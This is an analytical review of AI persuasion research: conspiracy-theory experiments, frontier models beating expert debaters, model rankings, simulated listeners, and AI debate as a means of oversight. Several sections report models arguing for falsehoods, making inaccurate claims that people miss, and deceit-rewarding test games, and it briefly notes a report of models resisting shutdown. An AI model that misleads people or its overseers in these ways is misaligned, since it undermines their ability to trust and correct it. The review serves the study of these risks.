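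Differences in belief do not explain this gap, since the models shifted beliefs by about the same amount in both directions. The gap was just as large among people whose beliefs had not moved the way the model was arguing. Costello and colleagues suggest that people are careful about posting claims that may turn out to be false, because doing so could damage their reputation.

The paper reports that arguing against conspiracy theories changed posting about three times as much as arguing for them in conversations where the model followed its instructions, and 28 times as much across all conversations. Most of the difference between these ratios comes from GPT-5.2, which made people less willing to post in support of theories it was supposed to promote. The smaller ratio is the better guide to what a model could do if it followed its instructions.

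### How people rated a model that misled them

In the first experiment, people rated GPT-4o more highly when it promoted a theory than when it refuted one. Its arguments averaged 4.11 out of 5, compared with 3.84, and people found it more informative and collaborative. Their trust in AI also rose more, by 0.51 points on a seven-point scale, compared with 0.37. The second experiment had similar results. This may be partly because participants had picked theories they found somewhat credible, so GPT-4o had to challenge their views when it argued against one.

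One sentence in the July version of the paper contradicts these findings. It says that ratings were 0.23 standard deviations higher, and trust 0.09 higher, for the model that argued against the theories than for the one that promoted them, based on pooled data from all the conversations in the four experiments where the model followed its instructions. But the discussion that follows again describes the model that promoted the theories as better liked.

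The later experiments could have reversed the earlier result only with a very large gap in the other direction. The pooled difference in trust is also nearly the same size as the differences in the first two experiments, 0.10 and 0.09, but has the opposite sign. The sentence probably has the two conditions swapped, so the results of the individual experiments are safer to rely on.

People who trusted AI more at the outset also changed their views more, whichever side the model argued, while frequent AI users changed theirs less. A misleading conversation that leaves someone more trusting of AI might therefore make the next one slightly more persuasive. Nobody tested a second conversation of this kind, however, and Liu and colleagues' quiz takers, who could catch some of the falsehoods themselves, became warier as they went on.

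## Frontier models against champion debaters and professional canvassers

The human persuaders in Liu and colleagues' quiz were survey workers with a chance of a £10 bonus, so Claude may have outperformed them because they lacked skill. In *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) set six models against much stronger opponents, including four world debating champions. The models were more persuasive than every group of humans, by four to eight points on a 100-point scale. They lost their lead over the best group only when the researchers made them write as briefly and as slowly as people do.

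The team posted the paper in June 2026 and revised it in November under the title *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. It reports four preregistered experiments, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to be persuaded. In three experiments the persuaders argued for positions on British policy, and in the fourth they asked for charity donations. Nobody had to defend a false answer, so the AI's lead is evidence about persuasion in general. The researchers also checked the persuaders' claims and asked people whether they felt lied to, which provides some evidence about deception.

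### Five groups of human persuaders

In the first three experiments, each participant rated one of ten positions from 0 to 100, had a text conversation of up to ten turns about it, and rated it again. The positions included keeping the monarchy, raising the state pension age and returning the Parthenon Marbles. Participants did not know whether their partner was a person or a model. A control group chatted with ChatGPT-4o about something unrelated to politics. The models used the information prompt, which had worked best in the team's earlier study of political conversations.

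The first group of humans were random laypeople from Prolific who did not prepare. The researchers chose the second group by holding a four-round tournament over three weeks, in which 1,154 Prolific workers competed to change people's minds, and inviting back roughly the top tenth.

The elite debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition and averaged nearly nine years of competitive experience. They chose the policy positions by vote, picking the ones they expected to argue best. Many later returned for coaching and a second attempt. The professional canvassers worked for a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations with the public over their careers.

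| Human persuaders | Number | Preparation | Pay | Persuasive effect | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | None | £12 an hour, plus £10 for the top tenth | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 4 days' notice, 3 hours' practice | £24 an hour, plus about £8 per conversation | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 7 days' notice | £140 an hour | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
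| Elite debaters | 56 | 3 weeks' notice, 8 hours' paid research, 1.5 hours' practice | £30 an hour, plus about £8.50 per conversation | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Coached debaters | 43 | About 6 weeks' notice, 16 hours' paid preparation, 7 hours' practice | £30 an hour, plus about £10 per conversation | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

In every group except the random laypeople, the four best persuaders also won prizes of £250 to £1,000. Pay per conversation depended on how well the persuader did relative to the AI. These persuaders had far more reason to try than those in the quiz, and much more time to prepare.

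All five leads are well outside the margin of error of about ±1.5 points. Skill and preparation helped the humans. Coached debaters had about twice the effect of random laypeople, but this closed only a little over half the gap with the models.

The comparison with canvassers is probably the least fair to the humans. Canvassers talk to people for a living, mostly about charities, but here they had to type arguments about pensions and protest laws, with no paid time to research them. They did about as well as the tournament winners. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that humans may be more persuasive in speech or face to face, where rapport could matter more.

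In the fourth experiment, the canvassers worked with a cause they knew, Save the Children. People who talked to Claude Opus 4.6 gave the charity 17.2 pence more of a £1 bonus than a control group did, while people who talked to a canvasser gave 6.4 pence more. The paper's claim of "nearly 3x" comes from this comparison, although Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, objects that gifts of pennies may be a poor guide to real donations.

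The researchers also estimated an effect for each persuader in the first two experiments, because an average can hide a few exceptional individuals. The best was a coached debater at 9.9 points, 4 points below the models' average in those experiments. This gap is slightly weaker evidence than it seems, because most persuaders had only 8 to 25 conversations, and the statistical method pulls such noisy estimates towards the group average, which makes outstanding people hard to detect. Without that adjustment, 3 of the 318 estimates were significantly above the models' average. If humans and models were equally persuasive, chance alone would produce about 16, so there is no sign of a group of people who are more persuasive than the models.

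The models' lead also depended on the listener. It was 8.7 points among people who were fairly opposed to the position at the start and 3.7 among those who were fairly favourable. Some of that difference is a ceiling effect, as in the quiz, because people who already favoured the position had less room to move towards it. The lead was also slightly larger among people who knew less about the issue (7.0 points) than among those who knew more (5.4).

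### Coaching the debaters and slowing down the models

For the second experiment, 43 of the debaters spent two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. They could argue with the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions, and see how far they had moved the other person in each of their earlier conversations. They could also see what the AI would have written at any point in those conversations.

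The debaters applied the lesson by writing messages that were 19% longer and making 54% more fact-checkable claims per conversation. But their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 point, which could easily be chance (95% interval −0.5 to 2.5).

The paper describes the gap as narrowing from 6.0 points to 4.1. The 6.0 is for the same contest as the 4.6 in the table, but it comes from an analysis that allows the models' effect to differ between experiments. Since the debaters gained only about a point, roughly half of the narrowing seems to come from the models doing slightly worse in the second experiment. Coaching may have helped, but by less than the change in the gap suggests.

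Limiting the speed and length of the models' replies made a much bigger difference. In the first experiment, debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the models produced 294 words almost at once. The researchers added a condition in which the models had to wait about 92 seconds before each reply and keep it to about 51 words.

The waiting was easy to arrange, but the models followed the word limit only loosely. The researchers therefore reset each model's target every day, using

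new target = (E − p × M) / (1 − p)

where E is the length they wanted on average, M is the model's average so far, and p is the share of the data already collected. Suppose that a model has averaged 61 words halfway through, and the goal is 51. The new target is (51 − 0.5 × 61) / 0.5, or 41 words, so that shorter messages in the second half make up for longer ones in the first. This matched the debaters' average length, though not the length of each message.

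Under these limits, the models lost their lead over the coached debaters, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points (interval −1.7 to 1.6). They did 4.2 points worse than their own unrestricted versions (interval 2.8 to 5.5). Participants were randomly assigned to a version, so the limits must have caused this drop.

A tie with these opponents is still a strong result. The slowed-down models moved people by nearly 10 points, about twice as much as random laypeople did in the first experiment. Speed and length can therefore explain why the models beat champion debaters, but they probably don't explain all of the models' lead over ordinary people, who also write at human speed but are less persuasive.

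### The number of claims

Hackenburg and colleagues think the models won because they fit more information into each conversation. The models made about 37 fact-checkable claims per conversation when unrestricted and about 12 under the limits on speed and length.

People's ratings of their partners fit this account. When the researchers slowed the models down, ratings of how strong their arguments were and how much people had learned each fell by nearly 12 points out of 100. Ratings of how much people enjoyed the conversation and felt understood fell by about half as much. The slower models also seemed more human, but this evidently did not make up for what they had lost.

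The researchers then compared claim density with persuasive effect across 13 conditions, each a group of human persuaders or a version of the AI. The number of claims, measured on a logarithmic scale, accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect between conditions. After adjusting for the number of claims, the researchers could no longer detect any difference in persuasiveness between humans and unrestricted models.

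The R² of 0.89 is weaker evidence than it looks because it describes only 13 averages. Averaging removes nearly all the differences between individual people and conversations, so the averages can fit a line closely even if claims matter only modestly in any one conversation. Thirteen is also a very small sample for this purpose. If the conditions were independent draws, the margin of error would run from about 0.67 to 0.97.

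The researchers also did not assign the number of claims. Conditions with more claims had longer messages and, in most cases, an AI as the persuader. People may have been persuaded by the length of the replies, by the effort that a long, instant answer seems to represent, or by better organised arguments. All of these would rise and fall with the number of claims, so they would produce much the same line on a graph. The limits on the models do not isolate the effect of claims either, because they changed the length and speed of the replies along with the number of claims.

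One comparison in the study suggests that persuasiveness depends on more than the number of claims. The coached debaters made 1.6 more claims per conversation, a 54% increase, going from about 3 to between 4 and 5. The slowed-down models made about 12 but were no more persuasive. When the researchers included these models in their analysis, humans were 1.4 points more persuasive than models making the same number of claims, a difference just short of statistical significance. The debaters apparently did something else well, such as choosing the right point or answering the objection the other person had raised.

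The density of facts within a message does not explain the lead either. In a typical conversation of about seven turns, an unrestricted model wrote around 2,000 words and made roughly two claims per hundred words. The slowed-down model made more than three per hundred but was less persuasive. The limits reduced how much the models could say in total.

The experiment shows that the models owed their lead over the experts to writing more, faster. It is reasonable to guess that the larger number of claims made them more persuasive, and this agrees with the team's earlier study. To test it, the researchers would have to hold length and speed fixed and vary only the number of claims. The experiment does suggest that confident wording, Liu and colleagues' explanation for Claude's win in the quiz, is a smaller factor, since a short message can sound just as certain as a long one.

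### Inaccurate claims that people did not notice

Accurate claims predicted persuasion less well than all claims did, with an R² of 0.75 compared with 0.89. If people were persuaded because they learned true things, accurate claims should have predicted it at least as well. This suggests that inaccurate claims also helped persuade people.

That difference is weak evidence, though. With only 13 conditions, one or two models that argued well and got many facts wrong could produce it, and the team's earlier study found a difference in the opposite direction.

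Some models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, and others were far less accurate. People's sense of being lied to was barely related to the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate. The correlation was 0.05, so the two shared only 0.25% of their variation.

The correlation may be weak partly because of measurement error. The automated system that checked the claims makes mistakes, and a single rating is a rough guide to what someone felt. Both kinds of error push a correlation towards zero. But even if half the variation in each measure were noise, which is a pessimistic assumption, the true correlation would still be very low, at about 0.10.

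An inaccurate claim can also be a mistake rather than a lie. A strict checker would mark a figure for the cost of the state pension as an error if it was 10% too high, but few people would feel deceived by it even if they spotted it. The low correlation is therefore better evidence that people fail to notice inaccuracy than that they would fail to notice a determined liar.

The quiz takers who grew wary of Claude could test it against answers they already knew. Here, the models looked for facts that were new to the other person, who had little time to look anything up when given 37 claims in 15 minutes. Under those conditions, a persuader seems to lose almost no trust by getting things wrong.

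The researchers assigned only policy positions, so it is harder to say how the contest would have gone with false answers. In the last experiment by Jones and colleagues, human persuaders' success rate fell by about half when they had to argue for a falsehood, while GPT-5's fell by about a fifth. If expert humans are affected in the same way, the models' lead over them would be larger on false answers than on policy. Competitive debaters may be affected less than most people, though, because they are used to arguing for whichever side they are given.

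### The effect after several months

The models' effect fell from 12.9 points immediately after the conversation to 1.9 points months later, about 15% of the original. In the team's earlier study, around a third of GPT-4o's initial effect remained after one month, so the two results are compatible with people slowly returning to their earlier opinions.

The models' lead over humans must have shrunk as well. It could have been at most 1.9 points by then, unless the human persuaders' effect had turned negative. This may partly explain why Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, found no evidence of the models' advantage outside experiments.

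Fading helps less when someone has to act at once. A person who approves a piece of work because of a misleading argument has already approved it by the time the persuasion fades. It is also uncertain whether false beliefs about facts would fade at the same rate as opinions about policy. People often hear about immigration and pensions, and much of what they hear will pull them back towards their old view, but nobody may ever contradict a false belief about an obscure technical question.

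### Older and newer models in the same contests

The six models were ChatGPT-4o and GPT-5.4 from OpenAI, Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.6 from Anthropic, Gemini 2.5 Pro from Google and Grok 4.20 from xAI. Because OpenAI and Anthropic each had an older and a newer model in the study, it could be used to test whether newer models persuade better. But the leads over humans are averages over several models.

Hackenburg and colleagues call Claude Opus 4.6 the consistently best performer, and chose it for the donation experiment for that reason. Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, lists both Claude models as the strongest persuaders in *Import AI 462*, followed by the models from OpenAI, Google and xAI. That order puts Opus 4.1 ahead of the newer GPT-5.4. A model's developer therefore seems to have mattered at least as much as its release date, and differences in post-training are an obvious possible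 reason.

A ranking does not show how far apart the models were, so Opus 4.6 could have beaten Opus 4.1 by three points or by a tenth of a point. The models also did not all take part in every experiment. Only three faced the canvassers on policy, and only Opus 4.6 raised money for charity. Comparing an old model with a new one may therefore also mean comparing different participants, recruited months apart, although the researchers found no meaningful differences between the experiments' overall results.

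Models and experts were more evenly matched in earlier contests, which might suggest that models have improved. In *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts*, an experiment with 4,955 people, GPT-4's written messages on divisive American issues rivalled those of human persuasion experts. *This House Debates AI* (2026) entered Llama 3.1 405B in formal debates with 20 experienced debaters. The model won 51.2% of the time and came sixth of the 21. Raters scored it higher than the humans for clarity and confidence, but about the same for evidence and for how convincing it was.

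Those contests took a different form, however, and the results for the slowed-down models suggest that form can matter a lot. When a frontier model from 2025 or 2026 gets the same number of words as a champion debater, the result is again a draw. In Anthropic's study, Claude 3 Opus was also about as persuasive as non-expert writers when both wrote at the same length. The change from a draw to a clear win may be due more to live conversation, in which a model can write five times as much as its opponent, than to any improvement in the models.

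The models' effect does not point to rapid growth over another year of progress either. In the team's earlier study, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved British participants by 15.4 points with the information prompt. The six models here, most of them newer, averaged 12.9 points. The positions were different, and half of the earlier conversations used a reward model, so the lower average is not evidence that models have become less persuasive.

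## Newer models compared with one another, on people and on simulated listeners

The contests with expert humans included six models but mostly reported the models' average lead over the humans. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared seven models individually in two experiments with a total of 19,145 participants. Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok 4 was generally the least. This order matched neither release date nor general capability. Other researchers have run cheaper tests in which a second model plays the listener. These tests cover newer models but are a poor guide to how people would react.

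### Seven models on two American policies

Chen and colleagues ran two experiments in 2025, one in August with 12,988 participants and one in November with 6,157. Both totals include people in control groups, and the August total also includes some who watched a campaign video instead of talking to a model. In August, four models argued either against raising the federal minimum wage to $15 an hour or for letting illegal immigrants pay the lower tuition fees that state colleges charge residents. In November, three newer models and Grok 4 argued about the same policies, but against whatever view the person already held. The persuasive effect is the share of people who ended up on the model's side, minus the same share in a control group that had no political conversation. The models declined to persuade in only one conversation, so differences in how often they tried cannot explain the ranking.

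In November, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an effect of 18.7 percentage points, GPT-5 15.6, Gemini 3 14.7 and Grok 4 11.8. Gemini 3 came third although it was the newest of the four and some analysts had called it the largest jump in general performance in more than half a year. In August the newest model, Grok 4, came last on tuition fees and third on the minimum wage, although it had scored about twice as well as OpenAI's o3 on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge.

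Only the widest gaps between the newer models are clear. On the minimum wage, Claude Sonnet 4.5 beat Grok 4 by 6.0 points, with a margin of error of at most 4 points. Its 2.2-point lead over GPT-5 could be due to chance.

Grok 4 was in both experiments, so it can serve as a baseline for the other models. The table gives each model's reported effect minus Grok 4's, in percentage points.

| Developer's older and newer model | Minimum wage, August | Minimum wage, November | Tuition fees, August | Tuition fees, November |
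|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, then 4.5 | 3.2 | 6.0 | 3.6 | 7.3 |
| GPT-4.1, then GPT-5 | −1.0 | 3.8 | 0.2 | 3.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, then Gemini 3 | 1.4 | 2.9 | 2.1 | 3.2 |

All six leads grew, as one would expect if each developer's newer model was a little more persuasive than its older one. But the evidence is weak. On the minimum wage, none of the increases is clearly outside the margin of error of about 5 points. Every increase also depends on Grok 4's results, so one unlucky set of conversations for Grok 4 in November would have raised every lead. The two experiments also had different participants and assigned the models' positions differently.

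Chen and colleagues conclude more confidently that recent gains in general capability have made models substantially more persuasive. They point out that the August models beat 30-to-60-second campaign videos, by 20.3 points to 13.5 on tuition fees, while an earlier study using Claude 3.5 found no significant difference between AI and human persuasion. But this compares results from separate experiments, and if general capability were the main cause, we would also expect it to predict how models ranked in persuasiveness within an experiment better than it did.

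### How the prompt changed the ranking

In half of the models' conversations, Chen and colleagues used a plain instruction to persuade. In the other half, they told the models to concentrate on facts and evidence, using the information prompt from Hackenburg and colleagues' study of British politics. The table gives the effects in percentage points, averaged over both policies.

| Model | Plain prompt | Information prompt |
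|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 (August) | 18.5 | 19.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (August) | 16.4 | 18.2 |
| GPT-4.1 (August) | 17.1 | 12.7 |
| Grok 4 (August) | 14.8 | 15.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (November) | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| Gemini 3 (November) | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| GPT-5 (November) | 20.4 | 11.0 |
| Grok 4 (November) | 10.4 | 13.7 |

The paper reports that the information prompt helped Claude and Grok and hurt GPT. The evidence for the harm to GPT is much stronger. GPT-4.1 lost 4.4 points, more than the margin of error of about 3, and GPT-5 lost 9.4. The gains for Claude and Grok are all small enough to be chance, although they were in the same direction in both experiments.

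GPT-5 was the most persuasive of the November models with the plain prompt and the least persuasive with the information prompt. A ranking based on one prompt is therefore weak evidence of which model would do best if someone tried several. Every model in the expert contests had the information prompt, which may have favoured Claude over OpenAI's models. The same prompt did help GPT-4o in the British study, so OpenAI's later models seem to respond to it differently.

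To find out why, the researchers had GPT-5.2 rate 4,790 conversations for ten persuasion strategies. Heavier use of named sources and numbers had no detectable link with attitude change. Calls to action, such as urging the person to sign a petition, had the strongest link, and GPT-5 used them unusually often under the plain prompt. But a model may well suggest a petition because the person has already changed their mind, in which case the call to action didn't cause the change.

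### Developers' own tests

In September 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, the company's rules for handling severe risks, which made persuasion a formal part of its safety testing. The new category covers models that someone could misuse to substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings. A company representative said the tests include human participants, according to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025). Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) lists manipulation as one of four main areas of risk, alongside weapons, cybersecurity and AI research. As noted earlier, the company found no demonstrable gain in manipulation skill from its previous models to Gemini 3 Pro, and Google DeepMind (2026) still describes the threshold for this risk as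 exploratory.

OpenAI's 2024 safety report on its o1 model included two games between models. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie, 2026) adapted both to run on other companies' models. In MakeMePay, the model under test plays a con artist who tries to get a donation from another model holding $100. In MakeMeSay, it tries to get the other model to unknowingly say a secret codeword. Both games reward deceit but don't require the model to argue for a false answer.

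Outsiders have trouble using such games to measure skill, because released models may refuse to play. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 refused every game of MakeMeSay and nearly every game of MakeMePay. Developers can avoid this by testing a model before its final safety training, so their results may be more informative than outsiders' results.

### Models as listeners

In most tests with a simulated listener, researchers ask a model how much it agrees with a claim, let another model argue with the first model, and ask again. This costs little, and nobody has to mislead a real person. Studies using this method have conflicting results on whether larger models are more persuasive.

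*Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (Cheng and You, 2025) uses a theory from economics in which a persuader chooses what information to reveal to a rational listener. Models argued about opinions with a listener played by Llama 3.1 8B, which gave its view on a seven-point scale. Over three rounds, the listener's view moved by an average of 0.42 points with Llama 3.1 8B as the persuader, 0.62 with GPT-4o, 1.04 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 1.27 with DeepSeek-R1.

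The paper describes this as persuasiveness improving with size. But most of the improvement is between models from different companies, which also differ in training. The comparison closest to a test of size alone is between Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B, where the gain rose only from 0.42 to 0.44.

The master's thesis *Persuasiveness and Bias in LLM* (Roy, 2025) compared four sizes of Qwen1.5, from 1.8 billion to 14 billion parameters. Larger models were little better at persuading, and sometimes slightly worse. The size of the listening model mattered far more. As a listener, the 7-billion-parameter model changed its answers most, while the 14-billion-parameter model hardly changed them.

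The four persuaders' effects would probably have differed more on human readers. On the curve that Hackenburg and colleagues fitted to single messages, increasing a model's size from 1.8 billion to 14 billion parameters adds about 2.6 points out of 100 (1.26 × ln(14/1.8)). Roy's measure may have hidden some of the difference because it records how much the listener's answers changed but not in which direction, so an argument that backfired counts as much as one that worked. The persuaders could also choose which side to argue.

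The choice of listener can matter more than the persuader. With a single message, DeepSeek-R1 moved Llama 3.1 8B by 0.23 points and Mistral 7B by 1.48. Llama 3.2 3B, a far weaker model, moved Mistral 7B by 1.21. Comparing that result with DeepSeek-R1's score against Llama would make the 3-billion-parameter model look five times as persuasive. Using the same listener for every persuader avoids this error, but the results then apply only to that listener. Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Inter-Agent Influence*, likewise found that models' success at influencing other AI agents varied substantially with the other agent and the setting.

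### How closely simulated listeners resemble people

Cheng and You note that in Anthropic's 2024 study of written arguments, a model's persuasiveness scores did not correlate well with human judgements. They tried to check their own simulated listener by having 45 people review 149 of its conversations, and found that its changes of view were reasonable in direction and size. That shows the listener's reactions were plausible, but not that the reviewers would have reacted the same way.

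Comparing simulated reactions with real ones to the same argument is a harder test. Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, used a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and publicly mark any reply that changes their mind. They collected 3,016 pairs of replies, one that had changed the poster's mind and one that had not, and asked eight models to play the original poster. The models misjudged 41 to 46% of the replies, while random guessing would have misjudged about half. GPT-5.5 did best. Other people might not have done much better, since predicting one stranger's reaction is hard. But the models' reactions matched one another more than they matched the posters'. Confident wording and new material made replies more successful with people. Confidence made no difference to the models' reactions, which were more favorable to replies that stayed close to the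 original post.

Simulated listeners can also be persuaded by repetition alone. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) included a persuader that only repeated that the claim was true, or that it was false. When the listener was an ordinary model, this persuader ranked second out of six, ahead of four of the five current models. In one case, repetition moved the listener's belief by 89 points out of 100, while GPT-5's arguments moved it by less than one.

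Moore and colleagues also built a listener that tracks several related beliefs and updates their probabilities after each message. Repetition came last against this listener, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did much worse than it had against the ordinary ones. The ranking of 2026 models therefore depended on how the researchers built the listener.

The new listener may be more realistic, but the evidence is weak. Another model scored it 81 out of 100 for human-likeness, compared with 80 for real participants and about 64 for the ordinary listeners. When the researchers tried to reproduce the belief changes of particular people, the new listener's average error was 0.143, barely better than the ordinary listeners' 0.145.

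Kowal and colleagues measure whether a model tries to persuade. Simulated conversations are more reliable for this than for measuring whether it succeeds, because the score depends on what the persuader writes, not on whether the listener gives in. The conversation may still develop differently than it would with a person. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026) cites evidence that simulated users are more cooperative than real ones and less likely to leave.

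### Nine tests of the same 15 models

Dementaviciute and colleagues ran nine automated tests on the same 15 models, from Llama 3.2 3B to GPT-5.6 Sol. The resulting rankings agreed only weakly, which suggests that the tests don't all measure one underlying skill. Average agreement among the eight reliable tests was 0.25, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. It was 0.35 among the ten smaller models and zero among the five most capable. Seven different models came first on at least one test.

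More capable models tended to do better on most of the tests that asked for open argument. On a test of changing a listener's opinion about social and political claims, the correlation between general capability and success was 0.90. In the test closest to deceptive persuasion, each model wrote paragraphs of misleading evidence for false answers to 120 factual questions, and GPT-4.1 mini read each paragraph and answered the question. The correlation on that test was −0.57, meaning that more capable models tended to do worse.

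The more capable models scored worse because they often declined to support the false answer. Claude Fable 5.1 declined in 84% of its paragraphs, and GPT-5.6 Sol corrected the falsehood in 64% of its paragraphs. Among paragraphs that did support the false answer, the more capable models ranked higher. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded with 91% of these, compared with a median of 63%.

This is the most direct sign in these tests that more capable models are better at arguing for falsehoods. It has two weaknesses besides the simulated listener. GPT-5.6 Sol may have declined to argue for the least plausible claims, leaving the easier ones, as GPT-4o seems to have done with conspiracy theories. GPT-4.1 mini may also have treated the paragraph as a source to answer from, in which case a clear statement of the false answer could be enough without a convincing argument.

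The reversal also shows that a low overall score can hide strong persuasive ability. If GPT-5.6 Sol argued for the false answer in 36% of its paragraphs and succeeded in 91% of those, its overall success rate was about 33%. A model that argued for the false answer in 88% of its paragraphs, like the least reluctant of the 15, and succeeded at the median rate would score about 55%. The weaker persuader would look much more dangerous, but that would change if someone found a way to stop GPT-5.6 Sol from declining to argue for false answers.

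## Judges choosing between right and wrong answers as AI advocates improve

In most of the experiments so far, nobody argued against the persuader. A false answer should be harder to defend against an equally skilled opponent. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving and colleagues therefore proposed debates between AI systems as a way for people to supervise models that know more than they do. The proposal assumes that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If so, judges should become more accurate as the advocates become more persuasive.

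The best evidence on how advocates' skill affects judges comes from reading-comprehension tests in which the advocates can see a text and the judge cannot. As the advocates improved, judges of debates became more accurate, while judges who heard only one advocate became less accurate. On other kinds of question, judges still tend to do better with a debate than with a single advocate, but the advocates' skill seems to matter much less.

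### Stories that only the advocates could read

The main test comes from *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024). They took questions about science-fiction stories of around 7,000 tokens and paired each right answer with a plausible wrong one. The judges had not read the stories, so they had to rely on the advocates, much as a layperson relies on experts.

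In the debate format, two copies of a model argued over three rounds. In the consultancy format, a single model answered questions and had to defend the wrong answer half the time. Both formats had a 900-word limit, so debate could not do better just by supplying more text. Advocates could quote from the story, and software marked a quotation as verified if it matched the text word for word.

In the main human test, 21 people made 953 judgements on 47 questions. The advocate was GPT-4-Turbo, a leading model at the time but now long out of date. The table shows how often human and model judges chose the right answer.

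| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate | Full story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 60% | 78% | 88% | 89% or more |
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% | 92.5% |

Debate raised accuracy by 28 percentage points for both the human judges and the model judge. Consultancy raised it by 18 points for the humans and only 6 for the model. After a debate, people who had never seen the story were nearly as accurate as the readers who had checked the questions for the original dataset. Letting human judges question the debaters did not change the judges' accuracy.

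### Rating the advocates

Khan and colleagues used two methods to make the advocates more persuasive without training them further. In the more effective one, the model wrote several drafts of each argument, and GPT-4-Turbo, which could not see the story, picked the one most likely to convince the judge. In the other, a second model criticised a draft and the advocate rewrote it. Neither method rewarded an advocate for being right.

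The researchers then held a tournament between 20 advocates, built from four models with different amounts of selection and rewriting. They rated each one on the Elo scale used in chess, where

chance of winning = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − own rating) / 400))

Each advocate also had separate ratings for arguing right answers and wrong ones. When a model debates a copy of itself, these ratings predict the judge's accuracy:

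accuracy = 1 / (1 + 10^(−g / 400))

The truth advantage, g, is the rating for right answers minus the rating for wrong answers. When g is zero, the judge does no better than chance. An advantage of 100 points gives 64% accuracy, and 200 points gives 76%. If extra skill adds 50 points to both ratings, g does not change, so accuracy does not change. Judges become more accurate only if extra skill raises the rating for right answers more than the rating for wrong answers.

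In this tournament, advocates with higher overall ratings had a larger advantage when arguing for the correct answer. The judge was also more accurate when higher-rated advocates debated copies of themselves on a new set of questions. The trend held for three different judge models.

The evidence from human judges is more limited. In a separate experiment with different questions, people judged debates between weaker models less accurately than in any of the experiments with GPT-4 models, where accuracy ranged from 86% to 92%. But they did about equally well with Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5 as advocates, although model judges had rated these two 139 points apart, and only 62 points separated Claude 2.1 from GPT-4-Turbo. The human results therefore show a difference between one strong advocate and two weak ones, and nobody has shown that people's accuracy rises steadily as advocates improve.

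### Why skill might help the truth more

The advocates' mistakes suggest why greater skill would favor the right answer. In 67% of the debates that human judges got wrong, the advocate of the right answer had chosen poor quotations, often missing a passage that would have settled the question. A more skilled advocate would find that passage. The advocate of the wrong answer can improve too, but the story seldom contains a passage that proves a false answer, and the opponent can rebut a misleading quotation by quoting the lines that follow it.

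Part of the advantage of defending the right answer may come from honesty training. Khan and colleagues noticed that advocates often conceded when they had to defend a wrong answer. They reduced this by choosing more plausible wrong answers and rewording the instructions. A deceptive model would not concede, so the truth might have a smaller advantage against it. Khan and colleagues say it is unclear whether debate would work with such models.

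### A wrong adviser with no opponent

In consultancy, a judge's accuracy depends on how often the consultant wins when right and when wrong:

accuracy = ½ × (win rate when right) + ½ × (1 − win rate when wrong)

Suppose a consultant is equally likely to argue for the right or wrong answer, and convinces the judge 80% of the time when arguing for the right one and 40% when arguing for the wrong one. The judge's accuracy is 70%. If the consultant improves to 90% and 65%, accuracy falls to 62.5%. If the consultant always convinced the judge, accuracy would be 50%, the same as guessing.

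These figures are invented, but Khan and colleagues found the same pattern with model judges. Choosing the best of several drafts helped consultants more when they argued for wrong answers, so the judges' accuracy fell as the consultants became more persuasive. Khan and colleagues suggest that the models' ordinary training had already made them good at defending right answers, which left more room to improve at defending wrong ones. In debate, the two sides cannot both win more often, because every win for one is a loss for the other.

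A consultant can also omit evidence without anyone pointing it out. In 74% of the consultancies that human judges got wrong, the judge had failed to draw out the key evidence from a consultant defending the wrong answer. When a consultant offers no contrary passage, the judge cannot tell whether none exists or the consultant is hiding one.

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) had already seen signs of this contrast in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, which compared GPT-4 with human advocates, most of them from a university debating team, on the same kind of story. In debates, judges were right 84% of the time with human advocates and 78% with GPT-4. In consultancy, judges were right 74% of the time with humans and 80% with GPT-4. Both differences are small enough to be due to chance.

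The judges' accuracy in consultancy depended on how well the consultants defended wrong answers. Human consultants arguing for the wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time, and GPT-4 only 13%. Later models have beaten ordinary people at defending wrong answers, as Claude did in the quiz, so the judges' good results with GPT-4 probably reflect a weakness that newer models no longer have.

### Quotations without arguments

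Earlier experiments with human-written arguments found no benefit from debate. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, gave 194 online workers 90 seconds to look at a story and choose between two answers. Some also saw short excerpts that a writer had picked to support each answer, and some saw both the excerpts and the writers' arguments. The excerpts made people more accurate, but adding the arguments did not improve accuracy further.

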